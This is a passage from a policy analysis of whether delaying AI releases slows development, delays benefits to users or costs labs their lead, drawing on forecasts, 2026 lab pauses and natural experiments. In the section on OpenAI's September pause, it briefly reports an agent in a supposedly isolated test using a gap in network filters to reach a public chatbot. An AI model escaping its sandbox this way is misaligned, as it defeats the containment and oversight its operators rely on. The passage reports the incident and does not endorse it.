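Most of their estimates concern two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can do nearly all white-collar work. The estimate for the compute cap concerns the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI models improve their successors so quickly that progress accelerates sharply.

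| Measure | What arrives later | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
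| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |
| Delay to public release only | Any of these | No published estimate |

The figures for pretraining and waiting periods are medians that Lifland reports, and the figure for the cap is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate. "Takeoff" here means the period of accelerating progress through the two milestones.

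In the group's model, an AI system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Software improves through research, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The amount of research depends on the computing power available for experiments and on the labor of humans and AI models. Better AI models therefore do more research, which leads to better AI models. The group runs its model many times, varying the quantities it is unsure about, and compares the dates with and without a policy.

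The six-week pretraining delay has little effect in this model because research continues. During those weeks the company can improve its methods, test them on small models and train its existing models further. The large run then starts with the improved methods. The company loses two to three days out of 42, so it recovers 93% to 95% of the lost progress, in the terms used earlier for an overhang.

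Amodei expected a smaller recovery. If continuing research makes up less than half the lost time, the next Claude will be more than three weeks late. Both estimates could be right, because a model can arrive weeks late without dangerous capabilities arriving much later. Lifland also suspects his group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

A waiting period slows progress more than a single late pretraining run does, because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. Consider a simplified case in which AI models do all the research, the speed of research is proportional to their ability, and ability doubles every 60 days. If each new model can be used for research only after 14 days, the model doing the research is at first about 15% weaker than the newest one. Slower progress then narrows the gap between the two models, so the rate of progress settles at about 13% below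 its former level. The first doubling takes 69 days instead of 60. Three doublings take 207 days instead of 180, a delay of 27 days. This delay grows with each doubling, unlike the delay from a single late pretraining run.

The group's medians follow a similar pattern. The delay to full automation of AI research is roughly as long as the wait at the lower end. The delay to white-collar automation is nearly twice that, because white-collar automation comes after more rounds of AI models building AI models.

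*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that compute caps slow development immediately, while waiting periods matter more in the long run. Today's models do only part of the research, so withholding the newest one from researchers slows progress less now than it will when models do nearly all of it. The paper rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and favors combining the two. It also separates waiting periods that apply only inside the company from "uniform" ones that keep the model from the public too. Both kinds restrict research use, so neither corresponds to a rule that delays only the public release.

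### How far to trust the figures

Lifland warns that the medians for the 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain and come from wide distributions. They are also based on the assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could divide its progress into small steps and argue that none of them counts. The real delay might therefore be shorter.

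The forecasts also assume that AI research will soon speed up enormously. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, perhaps 80% of which METR attributed to AI. But METR would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as its historical rate. If the true figure is near 1.3, AI is contributing much less to research, and making researchers wait for a new model slows them less.

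Tadepalli thinks METR credits AI with too much of the speedup in progress. A company whose researchers become more productive with AI has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Accounting for this extra computing power brings AI's share of the speedup below 50%. If Tadepalli is right, compute caps would probably slow development more than the group's model predicts, and waiting periods would probably slow it less.

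In Ronbodkin's model, changing one assumption moves the forecast by 20 months, which is longer than any delay in the table. The model separates two kinds of judgment that researchers need. The first is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up at full scale, which an AI system can learn because it can check the answer. The second is knowing which measured gains will be useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts that it can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

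### If computing power sets the pace

The economist Parker Whitfill and two co-authors built a model with no role for AI labor at all. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the measure of ability is METR's time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. They assume that

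*Y* = *F*(*AC*) and d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*,

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the computing power used for experiments. The second formula means that more experiments improve algorithms faster, while *β* allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Once algorithms have adjusted, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Because computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and his co-authors conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

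The paper tested one prediction on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and tests, and for 95% after a correction for inefficient training. The paper doesn't present this result as decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

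They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

These delays are far longer than those in the table because they come from years of slower growth in computing power. The model also assumes that AI research cannot speed itself up without more chips. Research labor is not an input, so a waiting period would have no effect in the model, and a release delay would matter only if it reduced the company's spending on computing power. METR's finding that AI has already sped up research counts against this assumption. Tadepalli's analysis makes the model more plausible, but AI still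 accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration in that analysis.

The two models nevertheless give similar results for a compute cap. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, which would take about 17 months to make up with computing power growing by 180% a year. If ability depends only on computing power, the cap would eventually delay progress by those 17 months, while Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of about a year. A policy that removes most research computing would therefore cause a long delay whether or not AI labor matters much.

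In simulations with a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, a company left with a tenth of its research computing power progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because research also depends on labor. If small cuts followed the same pattern, a company that lost 2.5% of its research computing power would progress about 2% more slowly and fall a week behind over a year, close to the nine days in the revenue example. The harm to research from a late launch therefore depends mostly on how much spending on computing power the company gives up.

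### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are the best available record of a leading company slowing down. Most restricted work inside the company, though news reports often called them model delays.

| When | What OpenAI held | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face hack | Frontier models running in research clusters with the ability to execute code or reach the internet | Other research; OpenAI soon restored limited code execution |
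| August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules; two weeks of reinforcement learning; the largest planned training run of that kind | Smaller-scale training, Astra work that met the rules, and preparations for launch |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use by the latest models | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
| Late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models; a later version launched in November |

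The August slowdown began with tests of Astra, which OpenAI later launched as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes pausing only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

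Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* cites a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI was also slowing research directly. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." Axios' follow-up, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, reports that the pause covers only some of the work.

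On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources toward safety. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that OpenAI moved many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring, and that its executives did not estimate the resulting delay.

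OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). One would expect this from a development slowdown, since the new model, Astra, was already far along and a pause in further training mainly affected its successors.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability, but judged the new safeguards strong enough for a launch. The newsletter that published Newton's *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026) was covering GPT-6 Astra by 3 September.

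OpenAI acknowledged in August that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That seems plausible, since stopping models from running code deprives research of automated labor and experiments. But the delays came from new rules for the laboratory, so they aren't evidence that waiting to launch Astra slowed research. People outside the company also can't tell how many days it lost. A two-week pause in one kind of training could delay research by much less than two weeks if other research continued, but the interruptions to experiments could add to the delay.

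OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) links the decision to growing reports of AI agents going rogue. 北京商报 reported that on 20 September an agent in a supposedly isolated test used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

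OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which this happened, and to begin a new one with more measures to align the model. Abandoning a run can cost more than pausing it, because the company loses some of the training it has already paid for. Customers noticed nothing at the time, since ChatGPT and the service for developers kept working. The public might notice months later, if a new model arrived late or was weaker than it would have been.

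Of these cases, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later is the closest to a delay in public release alone. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. The company decided that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) presents the decision as part of a wider effort to slow the technology's advance. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers waited at most about two months beyond the original date for a newer version.

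The November launch shows that OpenAI could hold back one version and still finish the next fairly soon. Nobody knows when GPT-6.2 would have been ready without the hold, so the hold may still have taken up research time. The training pause came in the same week, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the missed launch. If a model fails a safety test and researchers have to retrain it to be more honest or obedient, they also use time and chips that might have gone to its successor.

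OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes the separation between stages more explicit by setting out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but it has not published how much research time each requirement takes.

Outsiders could learn more if companies published the audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose, perhaps every two weeks. If a company delayed a release and its spending on capabilities research did not fall in later reports, the delay had probably done little to slow development so far. A spending cut caused by lost revenue might not appear until much later, when the company received fewer chips.

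## Does a later release delay the benefits to users?

A later release delays the benefits only for users who are otherwise ready to use the model. A programmer who already works with an AI model can switch to its successor within minutes of the launch, so a 30-day delay means 30 more days without whatever the new model adds. A hospital that needs three more months to connect its records to any AI model is unaffected if the newest one arrives a month late.

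If a user would have waited after the original launch date for something that doesn't depend on the new model, a release delay sets the user back only by the number of days it outlasts that wait. Suppose a new model was due on 1 July, but an accounting firm won't start using it until its staff finish their AI training on 1 September, a date that is the same whichever model they use. The firm would have waited 62 days anyway, so a 30-day release delay doesn't set it back at all, and a 90-day delay sets it back by 28 days.

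A later release delays the benefits by the same amount if the steps between release and use start only when the model arrives. If a hospital tests every new model for six months before using it, a model released 30 days late goes into use 30 days late. Clinical trials and government approval often work this way, so a launch delay isn't harmless just because they take years.

When customers buy software once a year, the loss from a delayed release falls on a few cases, but the average loss is no smaller. Suppose a hospital buys software every 1 October. A 30-day delay usually makes no difference, since a model due in May is still available in time if it comes out in June. But if a model slips from mid-September to mid-October, the hospital has to wait another year for it. If releases are equally likely on any day, the chance of this is 30 in 365, so the hospital loses 30 days on average, the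 same as if it could buy at any time.

### A coding assistant

Suppose a programmer saves 60 minutes a working day with the current model and would save 66 with the new one. During a 30-day delay, which contains about 21 working days, the programmer would still have the current model and so would lose only the extra 6 minutes a day, or 126 minutes in total. A million such programmers would lose 2.1 million hours.

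If a programmer usually waits a week before trying a new model, that doesn't reduce the loss from a later release, because the week also starts later. Similarly, slow uptake of the ulcer drug misoprostol postponed the harm from a long review without reducing it. But steps after the programming can absorb some of the loss. If a company publishes its software every quarter, or if one engineer has to approve every change and is already behind, code that is ready two hours sooner may reach customers no earlier.

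### A drug candidate

An AI system called Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin did in hours what usually takes researchers weeks or months. A candidate treatment still has to pass laboratory tests, trials in patients and government review before anyone can buy it.

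Suppose a new model proposes a drug candidate on the day of its release, and testing and approval take eight years. If the laboratory can start testing at once, delaying the release by 30 days means that patients get the drug 30 days later. That is a small addition to an eight-year wait, but the length of the wait doesn't reduce the delay.

The result changes if the laboratory is full. Suppose its next slot for an animal study opens four months after the model's original launch date and will go to the best candidate the laboratory has by then. The new candidate is ready in time with or without the delay, so patients get the drug on the same day. If a longer delay made the candidate miss its slot, the laboratory would test another one. It would lose only the difference between the two candidates' prospects, but people with the disease the new candidate targets might wait much longer.

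In both cases, the delay matters only if the older model could not have found the candidate. Researchers who already have a model that can search the literature and propose treatments can keep looking while they wait for the next one.

### The withdrawals and limits of June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 came close to testing these examples. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department put export controls on both models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

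The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. At 6:59 pm Pacific time it stopped getting replies and received an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July.

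*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these 19 days as a natural experiment. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a developer proposes a change by opening a "pull request", and someone with authority over the project accepts it by merging. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

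Developers who used Fable 5 switched models as soon as it was suspended. Fable 5 had helped with 82% of their pull requests while it was available, but it helped with less than 1% during the suspension, when about three quarters of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. Yet the share of pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had Fable 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. They also opened pull requests at a similar rate, averaging 5.0 a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

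A developer who opens five pull requests a day would open 95 during the 19-day suspension. If the merge rate were 1.4 percentage points higher, about one more of those requests would be merged, or about four more at the top of the interval.

This is good evidence that ordinary coding continued without the best model, but merging is a crude measure of what developers lost. They were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua examined, developers had merged their own changes in 95% of cases, so a merge is weak evidence that anyone else thought the code was good. Some developers may also have saved their hardest tasks for Fable 5's return. When Hua included all pull requests and gave each developer equal weight, the gain rose to 3.6 points, but this was the only variation of the analysis with a statistically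 significant gain.

Hua also studied ordinary upgrades in 2026, in which developers chose to move to a newer Claude model. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). If 2.4% is right, a developer who upgrades 30 days later loses about 0.7 days' worth of output. At the top of the interval, the loss is about three days' worth. Both are far below the 30 days one would get by treating the delay as a complete loss of the tool.

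The security organizations that lost Mythos 5 may have suffered more, because that model lacks the hacking safeguards that limit Fable 5. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on their work. But many volunteer projects already had more reported flaws than they could fix, so two or three weeks with fewer new reports probably did them little harm. Losing the model could have done more harm to a company that could fix its own code quickly.

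In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and the company released it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Customers waiting for access could still use GPT-5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, "a substantial improvement over GPT-5.5, but still short of Mythos", in a passage quoted by the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*. There seems to be no study like Hua's for this case.

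GPT-5.6 Sol was also cheaper than Fable 5. It cost $5 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and $30 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Delaying a release can therefore postpone lower prices as well as a gain in ability, and customers who had been rationing their use of an expensive model might care more about the price.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

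Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. Several groups of economists compared Italians with people in neighboring countries during the ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data on more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. But that figure covers only the publishing of finished versions of programs, which a typical user did on about one day in 40, and only users who listed an employer or other organization. Broader measures of activity showed no significant fall.

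*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced this paper a year later, covering more than 36,000 users and adding Spain to the comparison. It compared four workdays before the ban with four after it and found no significant change in overall output, though Italians resolved fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that people attach to a project. Less experienced users produced more without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been giving them wrong answers that they were slow to notice. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, jumped after the ban, so some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT. Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a separate AI coding tool.

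In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four during it and four after. They measured each user's output as the total of projects started, changes saved and pull requests opened. During the ban, Italian users' output fell by 6.4% and they took up fewer new programming languages. Their output returned to its earlier level afterward. In this study, less experienced developers gained the most output from having access to ChatGPT, contrary to what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

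The longer study is the better guide to a release delay of several weeks. A project's slowdown is hard to notice in four days, and a study that short may mostly capture people looking for workarounds. Over 20 working days, a 6.4% loss is about 1.3 days' work for each developer. But this estimate covers only one country in one month, so some other change in Italy could have contributed to the loss.

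The ban also affected finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. In an earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, they also found a wider gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares. According to Mirova, an investment firm, they found that the shares of Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. Share prices reflect many years of expected profits, so this figure doesn't measure what the companies lost in those four weeks. Investors did not know when the ban would end, and may have feared a much longer one.

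Hua's developers lost their newest model but kept one nearly as good, while many of the Italians lost the only AI tool they used. The measured loss was clearer in Italy, even though ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than Opus 4.8. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of the coding example, where a release delay deprives users only of the improvement over the model they already have. Using the 6.4% as an estimate for a delayed launch probably overstates the harm.

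### When the laboratory is the bottleneck

Scientists may lose less from a later release than their heavy use of AI suggests. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with an analysis of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

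The seven hours a week are what the scientists save with all the AI they use, compared with using none. If a new model raised the saving by a tenth, to 7.7 hours, each scientist would lose about three hours from a 30-day release delay. The value of those hours depends on what limits the research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, such as experiments or data collection. For them, a better source of hypotheses would mostly add to the number waiting to be tested.

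Checking AI output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. A 30-day delay in releasing a model that is good at proofs could therefore set some mathematics back by the full 30 days but slow much of biology little or not at all.

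A later release can still delay benefits to a laboratory that has a backlog of untested ideas. If the laboratory has 100 ideas and can test only ten, a model that is better at choosing the ten is more useful to it than to a laboratory with no backlog. The same is true of a model that designs shorter experiments or controls laboratory equipment. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. This limits how much a model that controls laboratory equipment could help at present.

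The survey has weaknesses. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they estimated their own savings. A growing backlog could also mean that AI has made people more optimistic about which ideas deserve a test. But a study of actual use supports the finding that AI helps unevenly. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Doing those tasks faster does little to speed up a project that is waiting for a laboratory.

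### How fast AI spreads

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that diffusion is slow. They separate the invention of a method from the building of useful products, the adoption of those products by individuals, and diffusion through the economy. Companies can improve AI methods quickly, but people and institutions have to change their habits, rules and organization before they get most of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these changes to take decades, and to take longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

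Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did not save much. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines. They also question figures that seem to show rapid adoption of AI. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours because many of them used it rarely.

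More recent evidence suggests faster adoption. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey use AI every day, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. The Italian ban reduced developers' output when ChatGPT had been out for only four months. Axios reported in June that use of Chinese open models had surged within weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, as users tried to cut costs. The developers who took up Fable 5 were using it for most of their work within three days.

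Those developers were unusual, however, because Hua selected them for having tried the model at once. They make up only about 3% of the two groups in the study. When Fable 5 returned, they used it for just 27% of their pull requests in the first two weeks of July. Price may be part of the reason, since Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only up to half of the weekly usage limit, and from 8 July charged for it separately. A new safeguard also blocked harmless coding requests more often. If developers would use a model for only a quarter of their work, delaying its release affects only that quarter.

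Both sides can be right because they describe different users. Scientists and programmers took up AI quickly when they could decide for themselves and needed little more than an account. Hospitals and government offices adopt it more slowly because they have to change the way many people work together. If a release is delayed, the first group gets the benefits later by almost the full length of the delay, although it usually misses only a modest improvement to a tool it already has.

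For the second group, slow diffusion is a reason to expect a small loss only if users can do the work of adoption with an older model, which they often can. If one improved electric motor had come out a month late, a factory owner who spent years rearranging machines around electric motors would not have finished a month later. Similarly, a hospital can negotiate contracts, connect its records and train its staff with today's model, then switch when a better one appears.

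The hospital cannot do this if today's model is too unreliable for the job and the new one is the first that is good enough. It then can't start preparing until the release, so a 30-day delay sets the whole project back 30 days, even if the project takes ten years. Models that are the first to be good enough for a job are rarer than ordinary upgrades, but they account for much more of the harm that a release delay can do.

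## Does a later release cost a company or a country its lead?

A release delay can erase a company's lead in the market without changing its lead in development. Suppose an American company, A, finishes a model on 1 March. Its American rival, B, finishes an equally good one on 21 March, and a Chinese company matches them both on 1 June. If a rule holds back only A's model for 30 days, A launches on 31 March, ten days after B. If the rule holds back both American models, A still launches 20 days before B, but the Chinese model arrives 62 days after the first American launch instead of 92.

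A's staff have had their model since 1 March in all of these cases, whereas a development slowdown would have delayed it for them too.

### Company against company

The fear of coming second gives companies a reason to launch too early. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies this as a preemption game, in which each player gains by moving just before the other. Two labs start developing a model at the same moment, and each chooses when to release it. The model improves with time, but by less and less. A lab that releases at time *t* earns

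*π* = e^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × *s*,

where *q*(*t*) is the model's quality by then, *v* is its value to customers, and *r* is the rate at which the lab discounts later income. The lab's market share, *s*, is *α* if it releases first, 1 − *α* if it releases second, and one half if the labs tie.

In Qi's main example, the first lab to release gets 70% of the market (*α* = 0.7). A lab with no rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, when the model had reached 91% of its maximum quality. Two competing labs both release at 0.38, when quality is only 32%, because that is the earliest time at which 70% of the market with a poor model is worth as much as 30% with a good model later. They release even earlier if the first-mover advantage is larger or if more labs compete. Once Qi counts the harm that bad models do to the public, the best release time is 2.64.

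Qi argues that a mandatory wait makes things worse. In this version of the game, a lab has to stop improving its model once it declares the model finished. Both labs would therefore declare earlier, by the length of the wait, and launch a worse model on the original date. A wait of 0.19 would cut quality from 32% to 17%.

This conclusion does not follow from Qi's own formula. A wait of length Δ that applies to both labs multiplies the payoffs from going first and from coming second by the same factor, e^(−*r*Δ), so it gives neither lab a new reason to hurry. Both would still finish at 0.38 and would launch the same model at 0.38 + Δ. In this game, then, neither lab loses its position when a delay binds both. Qi accepts that a wait improves the model if the lab can keep working on it, as Anthropic did when it built safeguards during the Mythos hold. The game also assumes that better models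 are safer, which is doubtful for a model whose main danger is its skill at hacking.

When a delay applies to only one lab in this game, that lab's market share falls from 50% to 30% and never recovers, because each lab releases only once. Real labs, however, keep releasing models. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios in June that the labs had been on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging".

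A company loses much less by launching second if it and its rivals keep overtaking each other. Suppose A gets 70% of the market it shares with B while its model is ahead, 30% while it is behind, and half when the two are level. Over a 120-day cycle, delaying only A's release by 30 days lowers its average share from 53% to 48%. If customers instead stayed forever with whichever company launched first, a delay that made A second would cut its share from 70% to 30%.

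Nobody has measured *α* for frontier models, and there seem to be no published figures for customers or revenue lost during a hold. The nearest evidence is about price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, as businesses moved to cheaper systems. Some customers clearly switch suppliers readily, but OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and most Claude users probably use it elsewhere, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. When the June order removed Fable 5, the developers in Hua's study mostly moved to an older Anthropic model, so the company kept most of their work.

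Levie also worried about progress, which he thought competitive pressure had helped to drive. His worry has some basis. According to Qi, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources from planned products to the response. If a rule had held Gemini back for 30 days, Altman might have declared the "Code Red" 30 days later. But labs don't wait for a rival's launch before starting their next model, so a hold would not add 30 days to every round of competition. A delay that binds all labs also leaves each with as many rivals as before.

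The risk of falling behind is harder to dismiss when one company slows its development alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. Qi reports that Kaplan explained the change by saying restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going. But by November, Anthropic was delaying pretraining on its own. Its next model may reach customers weeks late, although its lead in dangerous capabilities should shrink by much less.

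An industry-wide slowdown avoids this problem if companies can check on one another. In Qi's game, labs ignore promises that nobody can verify, but credible promises let both labs wait until 2.40, close to the best date for the public. Larsen and Dean propose audited reports on computing power, which could make such promises credible. They hope that companies able to prove they are slowing down would encourage others to follow.

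### How far behind the followers are

Much of the evidence on China's position comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are mostly Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

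Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, considers only hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The writer Dan Wang gives an overall judgment in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

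| Estimate | Who is behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, from China | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
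| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Chinese labs | 6 to 9 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public scores make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Estimates of the lag vary most for hacking. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones, but Barry's later comparison puts open-weight models half a year behind.

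Release delays also distort these figures. Amazon Ergo's lag was 177 days, measured from the release of Claude Fable 5, whose score it matched. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale when it announced the model, 63 days before Fable 5's release, and it had scored as well as Fable 5, Ergo's lag would have been 240 days. Delaying a release can therefore make rivals appear to be catching up when they have made no extra progress. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

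### What rivals can copy

Holding back a model also keeps rivals from training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Distillation gives rivals much of the benefit of the research and trial and error that the developer paid for, for the price of the queries.

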